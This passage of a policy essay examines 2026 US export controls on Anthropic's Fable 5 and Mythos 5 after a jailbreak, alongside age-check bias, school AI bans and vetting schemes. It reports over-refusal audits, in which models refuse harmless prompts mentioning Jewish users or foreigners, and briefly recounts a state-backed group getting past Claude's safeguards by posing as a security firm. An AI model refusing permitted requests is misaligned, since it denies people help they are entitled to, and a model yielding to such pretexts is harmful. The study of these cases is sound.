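Lutnick's letter cited, without giving details, a risk that the models would end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Other explanations came out over the following days. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks said the administration hoped to lift the control once the company fixed the problem. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until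 the government hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the order.

The jailbreak can explain only the part of the order that covered Fable 5, because it bypassed that model's safeguards and the organisations with Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards to bypass. Worries about who those organisations were explain the rest. Herrera and Nolan report that, weeks earlier, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected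 of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denies any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off one global telecommunications company at the government's request. So the government already had a precise and effective way to deal with a customer it suspected.

Accounts of the talks on 12 June conflict. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. If Anthropic did refuse a reasonable request, it shares the blame for what its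 customers lost, but its foreign customers had no part in that refusal.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a congressional committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to review a letter of this kind. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

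### Anthropic's objections and the terms of return

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds. It thought a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

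Anthropic later published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which showed that several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic had much to gain from this result. But Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, interviewed a Wall Street Journal reporter who said that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also considered the order an overreaction. And by Anthropic's account, testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. Fox Business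 reported the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, but this claim is weaker because no published tests support it.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the organisations were American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

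In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

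This repair shows that a milder measure existed, one that places a small burden on people who make certain requests, regardless of their nationality. The government could reply that the classifier took two weeks to build and the danger was immediate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, suggested at the time that Anthropic put up a crude filter at once, even one that blocked twice as many requests as before, because a model that works nine times out of ten is much better than none. Neither side seems to have pursued this before the letter went out.

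### Did nationality track the danger?

Nationality is only weakly related to the risk in Lutnick's letter. Nearly everyone who works for a hostile intelligence service is foreign to the United States, but so is about 96 per cent of humanity. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, and an order limited to those countries would have served the same stated aim while sparing several billion people. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, accepts that the public record gives the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

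The best argument for the wider order is that a spy can work through someone in a third country, but a spy can also work through an American or pretend to be one. As Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed had Chinese state backing had used Claude to target about 30 companies and government bodies. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm, and it could presumably have invented an American address too.

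If the danger was the jailbreak itself, nationality hardly mattered. The order as written would have let any American criminal keep using Fable 5 with the jailbreak unrepaired. The British government made the same mistake with foreign suspects in the Belmarsh case. Anthropic had a similar complaint, because the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. However, OpenAI limited the release of its next model later that month at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

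The government's aim is less clear. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post that Backlist reproduces, Amodei told Lutnick that Anthropic couldn't have the model out because of the ban on foreign use, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If this is accurate, the government wanted the models off the market, and restricted foreigners' access to achieve this because export law gave it the power to do so. Officials then didn't need to think foreigners more dangerous than Americans. But they may have used the loss of access to put pressure on the company, since Sacks presented the repair as the way to end the control. By Quinn's standard, that would need a stronger justification. The official who wanted the models locked down for a few weeks had a more defensible plan, because it required only that nobody use them and would have worked just as well if nobody had minded losing access.

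The order is easier to defend against the charge that it demeaned people. A rule that treats a Norwegian, a Kenyan and a Chinese general alike hardly marks any of them as inferior. This defence is weaker for Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the company had already chosen and trusted to build the models. The government had good evidence about them available but ignored it for two weeks. When it exempted them, it also exempted foreigners at the approved organisations, so a French engineer at an American power company could use Mythos 5 while an American at a small start-up could not. By then officials were relying on a person's employer, which is a better guide to risk than a passport.

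### What the general shutdown changed

Anthropic's shutdown extended the loss of access to Americans. Whether this was levelling down depends on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. If it was, the shutdown fixed the order's worst flaw by also cutting off American criminals, which made the public safer. If Anthropic's tests are right and other models could do the same things, Americans lost access with no gain in safety, and no foreigner was better off.

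Foreigners did gain in one respect. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for drafting court documents, employs developers who work from Canada. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones, those developers would have lost access while rivals with only American staff kept theirs. Instead, the shutdown cut all of them off at once. Legion still sued the government, saying that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reported. That claim is hard to believe, since the model had been on sale for less than four days, but Legion's complaint about its Canadian staff is a good one.

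The shutdown also gave foreigners powerful allies, because it affected Americans too. Events in June fit Justice Jackson's view that officials are more careful with burdens that fall on everybody. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, an American company went to court, and the order ended within three weeks. By contrast, foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after American organisations had regained access. One episode doesn't prove much, and the delay may have had security reasons, since Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model.

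The restrictions affected some users more than others. Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which was probably enough for most people but not for security teams, who needed the strongest model.

Next time, foreigners may lose access while Americans keep it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls can obey an order like Lutnick's by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would then have to prove their nationality, a much smaller burden than losing the model.

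### What a state owes its own citizens

A defender of the order can say that governments exist to protect particular people. Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), argued that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that most of these duties are assigned to states because this works better, much as hospitals assign each patient to a doctor. A doctor doesn't insult other patients by treating her own. On this view, the American government may help American hospitals repair their software first and keep tools for breaking into that software away from people it cannot investigate or prosecute. The governments of Portugal and Brazil may do the same for their own people.

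Export law supports this defence, since it has long distinguished by nationality. A foreign engineer at an American technology company may already need a licence to see certain designs, so she can't be wholly surprised if she needs one for a model too. But this precedent is weaker for AI. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which Lawfare takes as a sign that the existing law didn't cover it. Long practice also makes such restrictions predictable without showing that they are fair.

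The government's strongest argument is that it was responding to an emergency. On 12 June officials believed that a tool for serious cyberattacks was available worldwide. They couldn't vet hundreds of millions of users over a weekend, and nationality was a category the law already defined. If they were right about the danger, a crude ban for a few days was better than doing nothing, and most foreigners made only a small sacrifice to help prevent serious harm.

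Cosmopolitans, who think that every person matters equally regardless of nationality, can accept much of this. Many of them allow that a father may spend his money on his own daughter instead of the girl next door, but not that he may throw away that girl's medicine. Goodin himself pointed out that states may do things to their citizens, such as conscripting them, that they may not do to foreigners, so foreigners are sometimes better protected than citizens. Special duties explain why the American government need not buy AI models for Portuguese hospitals. They don't so easily explain why it may stop a company from selling models to those hospitals. It may do so if the sale is dangerous enough, as with weapons, but then it is mainly the danger that justifies the restriction, and citizenship adds very little.

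Goodin's account also gives a reason to keep vetted foreign hospitals on the list, which defenders of the order may not like. If a patient's doctor can't treat her, the other doctors have to help. Similarly, Portugal's government cannot give its hospitals anything as good as Mythos 5, because only a few countries can build a frontier model, so part of the responsibility passes to those who can.

Foreigners who live in the United States have a further claim. Michael Blake argued in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that a state owes special concern for equality to the people it coerces through its laws. It taxes them and can imprison them, so it must be able to justify its rules to them. This is one of the most influential arguments for partiality, and it covers resident foreigners as well as citizens. An Indian engineer in San Francisco pays American taxes and obeys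 American law, but she cannot vote the officials out. Her sister in Delhi has a weaker claim on the American government. Export law partly recognises the claim of resident foreigners by counting permanent residents as insiders, but someone can live in the country for ten years on temporary visas and still be treated as an outsider.

The emergency could justify a crude order for a short time, provided officials had good evidence that Fable 5 made new attacks possible. It did not justify leaving out exemptions that would have taken an hour to write, such as one for Anthropic's own staff, or keeping the order in force "until further notice".

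### Exclusions that companies choose

Albergotti notes that Anthropic already refused to let anyone use its products from within China. That rule applies by location regardless of nationality, so a Chinese student in Boston may use Claude while a German manager in Shanghai may not. People can escape it by moving or travelling. Location is still a very crude guide to danger, because almost nobody in China works for military intelligence, and the attack disclosed in 2025 suggests that those who do can get around the rule.

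Foreigners were also at a disadvantage before any order. When Anthropic first offered Mythos in April, all 12 launch partners were American technology or financial companies, and the roughly 40 companies that followed were American too. For a bank in Lisbon, this was much the same as a ban. Foreign governments and businesses pressed for access. Anthropic could say that it had to start somewhere, that these companies ran critical systems, and that it owed no customer a sale. This answer is reasonable for the first few weeks, but it gets weaker the longer Mythos stays the best defence against attacks that every bank has to expect.

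By July it was hard to tell who chose the names on such a list. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited two unnamed sources who said the government had begun to decide which companies and agencies got the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. A foreign bank left off the list may therefore not know whom to ask for a reason.

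Some regional exclusions are unrelated to how dangerous the customers are. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union because it found the rules there unpredictable. Europeans without access could blame Meta or their own regulators, but they could at least vote on who wrote the rules.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best-known natural experiment on blocked access to AI took place in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age question. Developers in neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so economists could compare them with developers in Italy.

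Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing website. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass blocks increased, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from people evading the ban, and some from people returning to their old ways of working.

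A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions. The ban also affected investors' expectations. Bertomeu and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9 per cent worse than those of less exposed ones.

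These results show that a group's losses under a ban can differ from expectations, and can shrink within days if people find a way around it. But the results are a poor guide to the size of the burden today. In 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and wrote short pieces of code that a programmer had to check. A company whose AI agents now do days of work on their own would have much more to lose. The shutdown of June 2026 will be harder to learn from, because everybody lost Fable 5 at once, so no neighbouring country can serve as a comparison.

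### When a substitute is close at hand

A blocked user loses the difference between the model she had and the best one she can still get, plus the trouble of switching. The safety gain is likewise the difference between what an attacker could do with each model. A good substitute therefore makes a restriction both less burdensome and less useful. Cody argues that the June order did little for American security because GPT-5.5 remained available, and this is right as far as the flaws in Amazon's report are concerned. The availability of GPT-5.5 also weakens the complaint of anyone who could have used it instead.

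But the two effects need not be equally large. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did so more often. Suppose its success rate were three in ten. Having to use the weaker model would then cut an attacker's chance of success from 30 to 10 per cent if he could try only once. With ten independent attempts, his chance of at least one success would fall only from 97 to 65 per cent, and with 20 attempts the weaker model would give him an 88 per cent chance. Attackers who can keep trying therefore lose little from having to use a weaker model, while a security team may lose more because it has to find the flaw before they do.

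Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the case for the restriction. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people move to unsupervised ones. Anthropic kept Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to detect attacks, but nobody can do this for a model on a private computer. Anyone can also remove such a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. To show that people do move, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent said that their organisations suspected or had evidence of staff using forbidden AI tools. The survey is evidence that people get around bans, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm, and an employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot is not an attacker. Gomes's claim that restriction may reduce safety is plausible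 for models with close substitutes, but much less so for a model that is far ahead of the others.

Open-weight models also affect who bears the burden. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs, according to research that Gomes cites. People elsewhere can still download a smaller model and run it on an ordinary server, so a country that loses access to a hosted frontier model has a fallback. If governments also restricted downloadable models, rich countries could keep using their own systems, but the rest would lose that fallback. Anyone who proposes both restrictions therefore owes these countries far more than someone who proposes restricting only hosted models.

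Cody also thinks that controlling AI models is futile, because a model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. This is true of a model whose weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points. Fable 5's weights were never public. Its users sent questions to servers run by Anthropic or its partners and got answers back, and within five hours of the letter nobody could use it.

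Such control lasts until someone else offers a comparable model, which may take only months. A restriction can still do lasting good if defenders use the time to repair their software. Before the shutdown, the organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important programs. This is the best argument for giving some people access before others, and it supports including foreigners, because banks in Lisbon and Boston run much of the same software.

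## Identity checks, age limits and safety filters: measured differences between groups

New York's chatbot law requires both a 30-year-old woman born in India and a 30-year-old man born in Japan to prove that they are adults. If they do it by showing their faces to a camera, the woman may be many times as likely as the man to be judged too young by the software.

### Guessing age from a face

The best measurements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests age-estimation software for any company that submits it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) reports results for 33 programs run on about 11 million photographs of people whose ages were on record. The photographs came from visa applications, immigration offices, arrests and border crossings. When NIST knew a person's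 country of birth, it grouped them into one of six regions, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. South Asia, for example, covers Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Myanmar, Nepal and Pakistan, according to NIST's *daon_001* (2026), a results page for one program.

Age estimates are often a few years off, so a service for adults usually sets a "challenge age" well above 18, commonly 25. It admits anyone who appears to be at least that age and asks everyone else for other proof of age. The table gives the share of adults whom a program from the company Yoti would have challenged based on their border photographs.

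| Adults challenged, by sex and region of birth | Aged 22 | Aged 25 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, South Asia | 44% | 27% | 10.4% |
| Women, West Africa | 40% | 28% | 11% |
| Women, South-East Asia | 27% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Men, Eastern Europe | 50% | 14% | 1.2% |
| Men, East Asia | 30% | 8% | 0.6% |

At 30, women born in South Asia are 17 times as likely to be challenged as men born in East Asia. At 22, men born in Eastern Europe are the most likely to be challenged, because the software estimates their age more accurately. It correctly places them under 25, so their burden comes from the safety margin. Testing at a single age would therefore give a misleading picture of which groups are most burdened.

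The pattern also varies between programs. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) presented results in which the average error in good photographs ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press report on NIST's May 2026 results, found that the gaps between groups were shrinking in the newest programs. One of these, from Entrust, wrongly rated more men than women as too young (12.8 per cent compared with 6.0 per cent).

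In immigration-office photographs, the Yoti program misjudged 5.6 per cent of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older, compared with 0.8 per cent of boys the same age. If the forbidden chatbot features are as dangerous as New York's legislators think, these errors would expose a larger share of girls than boys to that danger.

NIST tested prototype software on stored photographs, whereas a real user can move to a better-lit room and try again, which may help a lot. Border officers take their pictures with a webcam, often at an angle and in poor light. With the better photographs from immigration offices, the same program challenged only 2.3 per cent of 30-year-old women born in South Asia and 0.4 per cent of men born in East Asia. This suggests that people with cheap phones and dim rooms will fail more often, whatever their origin.

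### From a wrong guess to a lost service

NIST's acceptance rates for the border photographs, 89.6 and 99.4 per cent, look fairly close. Suppose that 100,000 people from each of the two groups try to use a chatbot, and that 10 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men have no document the company accepts. These shares without documents are invented.

| 30-year-olds | Women born in South Asia | Men born in East Asia |
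|---|---|---|
| Try to get access | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pass the face check | 89,600 | 99,400 |
| Must find another proof | 10,400 | 600 |
| Have none and lose access | 1,040 | 12 |

A difference of about ten percentage points in acceptance produces a ratio of 87 to 1 among the people who lose access. Most people asked for a document lose only the minute it takes to photograph a passport, so the serious harm falls on those who don't have one. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Far fewer people in New York lack proof of identity, but those who do are likely to include recent immigrants, homeless people and people who neither drive nor travel abroad.

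A face scan is enough to meet New York's rule on alternatives to government identification, but an adult who fails the scan may be left with only methods that require a document.

Companies also have a reason to challenge more people than necessary. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would cut the share of girls whom the Yoti program wrongly admits from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent, but raise the share of adults it challenges, averaged over ages 18 to 71, from 9 to 15 per cent. Since New York's law doesn't penalise wrongful refusals, a cautious company will choose 28.

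The same people may repeatedly fail age checks. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. The programs nearly always overestimated his age, often by about five years. Someone whose age the programs consistently underestimated would be challenged at one service after another.

California's Adam's Law lets a company avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for minors. In the example, this would take the restricted features from all 200,000 adults instead of 1,052. That comes close to levelling down, since the 1,052 would still lack the features. It isn't levelling down because it would protect minors whom a face check would have let through. A company should first look for a proof of age that the 1,052 adults can provide.

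### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). These restrictions are mandatory because public school districts are public authorities and pupils can't opt out of their rules.

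There is little good evidence on which pupils lose most from a ban on AI. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Some pupils may therefore gain from a ban, as less experienced Italian programmers seem to have done briefly when they lost ChatGPT.

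Pupils with no substitute at home probably lose the most. A girl whose father can explain fractions, or who has her own laptop and chatbot subscription, still has help after school, but a boy who arrived from Honduras last year and used a school account to translate his worksheets may have none. This is a guess, which the districts could check by comparing the results of pupils with and without AI at home. In the meantime, exempting translation and disability aids would have little downside.

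A moratorium can affect some year groups and not others, which weakens the usual defence of age limits, that everyone bears them in turn. If Los Angeles lifts its ban after two years, people who were 17 in 2026 will have left school without ever using AI in class, while pupils a few years younger will be able to use it. A permanent ban would treat the year groups more equally but would do more harm if it were a mistake. The younger pupils' advantage is a reason to offer the older ones a course on AI before they leave, though a poor reason to keep a bad ban.

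### Whom safety filters refuse

A safety filter can refuse people's requests without checking anyone's identity. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to hateful requests that differ only in the group they target. They filled in 800 templates, such as a request for an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs, with each of 41 groups and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Across the models, refusals were most common when the prompt targeted Mexican, transgender or Jewish people, and least common when it targeted American, Canadian, French or Taoist people.

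These refusals protect the people targeted in the request. If a model refuses to write stereotypes about Mexicans but writes them about the French, the French are the ones with reason to complain. The audit is good evidence of unequal protection, but it doesn't show that Mexican users get less help.

Harmless prompts can show whether safety filters treat groups differently. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected over 7 million answers from 21 downloadable models and used two of those models to classify them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6 per cent of harmless prompts overall. A closely related model refused to respond to a message that said only that its writer was proud to be Jewish. People who write about their own community presumably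 run into such refusals most.

Across the 21 models in the audit, there was almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and resisting harmful ones, which gives little support to the argument that these refusals are needed for safety. On one set of prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 11 per cent of the harmless ones and gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both, with 0.8 and 0.16 per cent, which shows that a filter can burden users less without being less safe. Most of the models are small and some are several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's frontier models.

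Other studies varied the user instead of the topic. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that a version of Claude refused almost 11 per cent of questions from users described as foreign, less educated and not native speakers of English, compared with 0.03 per cent for GPT-4. Some gaps of this kind have since nearly closed. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu, or about eight Zulu questions if the questions were split equally among the languages. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

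*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B declined 34.6 per cent of political questions when the user's profile suggested a conservative, 1.6 times the rate for liberal profiles. In the newer commercial models, refusal rates varied greatly by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72 per cent of questions about abortion but only 2.5 per cent of those about Ukraine.

An audit that counts only outright refusals can also miss a gap between groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found only 38 refusals in all its tests of Google's Gemma 3. But the model gave evasive answers to 28.6 per cent of prompts from users who said they were Black and 20.0 per cent from users who said they were white. When only the user's dialect hinted at race, the rates were 5.3 and 4.3 per cent. Both groups therefore got more evasive answers when they stated their race, and the increase was larger for Black users.

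### Refusals as a question of fairness

Bias tests usually measure what a model writes, and often exclude refusals as missing data. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, argue that refusals should count as fairness outcomes because they decide who can get information, explanations or creative work. Otherwise, a company could improve its model's bias score by making the model refuse to discuss a group it writes stereotypes about. They propose a "Fairness Card", on which a developer would report refusal rates for each group, its definition of a refusal and the prompts it used.

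This is right for harmless requests, but for harmful ones a lower refusal rate means less protection, so a card that mixed the two would be hard to interpret. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Vladimirova and her co-authors tested one model for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. The model exceeded a 5 per cent limit for all four groups when it continued stories and for none when it wrote personnel memos, so an honest auditor could have published either result. Regulators should therefore require tests with several kinds of prompts before they treat a refusal gap as proven or absent.

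Whether an unequal filter wrongs people in the same way as a mandate depends on how the filter came about. New York's law specifies which features a chatbot must withhold from minors, so the state is responsible for those refusals. Nobody ordered a model to refuse to respond to the word "Jewish", so a user who gets that refusal has a complaint only against the developer. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 is an intermediate case. No statute required it, but Anthropic built it while the government was keeping the model off the market, so the government shares responsibility for the harmless requests the classifier blocks.

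The government should not share the blame for every mistake. If a law requires models to refuse to help with weapons, and one developer complies while refusing 1 per cent of harmless requests, a rival that refuses 11 per cent is responsible for most of the difference. The government is more to blame if the law punishes only failures to refuse dangerous requests, because legislators can then foresee that companies will refuse too much. They could fix this by also setting a limit on wrongful refusals.

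### Vetting people and purposes

Vetters check what an applicant wants to do and whether there is good reason to trust her, which indicate danger much better than her nationality does. They can admit an Iranian-born cancer researcher with a spotless record and exclude an American with convictions for hacking. Vetting can also be precise, as when Anthropic reportedly cut off a single telecommunications company at the government's request.

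*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of AI systems. Anyone may use the first tier, which is for learning, without giving a name, because its models are deliberately limited. The second tier is for research and business, with identity checks that get stricter as models get more capable. Only vetted organisations may use the third tier, frontier AI, and the supplier records what they do and can withdraw access.

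A system gets a provisional tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and its declared purpose and safety record. Its final tier is the highest of the four. A frontier model sold as a school tutor would score 1 for its purpose but 3 for its capability, so it would be placed in tier 3 and pupils could not use it freely. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers instead of developers.

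Toh and Jain's tiered model spares most people any check, and the burden grows with the danger. But the top tier is for organisations. A retired engineer who finds software flaws at home, or a village clinic with no legal department, may be trustworthy and still have nobody to fill in the forms. Toh and Jain admit that their model concentrates capability among fewer users, and think a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers would reduce this. The model includes no appeal procedure, so applicants cannot contest a wrongful rejection.

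Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations an early version of Mythos in April 2026, had a similar problem. Places went to a short list of companies, and a bank not on the list could not earn a place by meeting a standard. The case for being selective was still strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, while the practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear. If that is right, restricting access held back attackers, who need to exploit flaws, more than defenders, who mainly need to find and fix them.

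*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) shows why limited places matter when AI models act as gatekeepers. Five language models played a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, wherever the requester came from. The main experiment made the models choose between two requesters, one from a richer "Global North" country and one from the "Global South". It paired 32 Global North countries with 80 Global South countries, in both orders, for three kinds of request and four academic ranks, for a total of 307,200 prompts across the five models.

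| Model | Chose the requester from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 14.9% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poor countries. They nearly always chose requesters from Rwanda and Uganda, but chose those from Qatar, which also counts as Global South, much less often. The order of the names also mattered. Llama chose the northern requester in 95 per cent of the prompts that listed that requester first. In a separate test of academic rank, GPT-4o chose the doctoral student over undergraduates, postdocs and professors in 1,567 of 1,568 cases. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of cases, usually on the ground that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination.

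The setting is artificial and none of the requests was dangerous, so the experiment can't show how a model would vet applicants for a frontier system. But it shows that an agency that delegated such choices to software could reverse the outcome for whole continents by changing its supplier. It also suggests that much of the unfairness comes from having to choose between applicants. A programme with 50 places has to rank trustworthy people against each other, and nationality, rank or fame may then decide between them. Admitting everyone who meets a fixed standard avoids the need for this ranking.

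### Making checks fairer

A fixed standard only helps applicants if they can read it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called companies' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining "trusted". They want companies to publish which groups may chat with a model, retrain it or download it, and to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. Spies will also read the criteria, so a government may have to keep its methods of detecting spies secret, but it can still tell a hospital in Lisbon which security certificate the hospital needs.

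Appeals correct mistakes that no criterion can prevent. In the earlier example with two million users, a check stopped 24 of 30 attackers and wrongly barred about 20,000 harmless people. If appeals restore access to nine in ten of those harmless people and wrongly restore it to one in ten of the attackers, the number of harmless people barred falls to 2,000 and about two more attackers get through. The check then bars about 93 harmless people per attacker stopped, instead of 833. If each attack could kill thousands, even two more attackers is too many, and reviewers would have to be much stricter. For an age check on a chatbot, the trade-off is clearly worth it. Appeals have to be quick, though, because a student who regains access after her exam gains very little.

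For people without a passport, another kind of proof helps more than an appeal. Hanaoka and colleagues mention payment cards that banks issue only to adults, age data from a trusted device, and a match with a photograph from an earlier check. They also report that comparison with an old photograph, taken at a known age, cut one program's average error from 3.0 to 2.0 years. Some users will dislike having that photograph stored, so it should be optional. A teacher, doctor or social worker could also vouch for an adult who has no bank card or papers.

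Auditors should count the adults who fail an age check in each group, because when nearly everyone passes, a measure based on passes can hide large differences in failure rates. NIST summarises differences between groups with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups fare alike. For the Yoti program's acceptance of 30-year-olds in border photographs, the coefficient is 0.02, which suggests almost perfect equality. Applying the same formula to the share of each group that the program challenges gives 0.48. Auditors should also follow the people who fail to the end of the process, because some adults will give up when asked for a passport.
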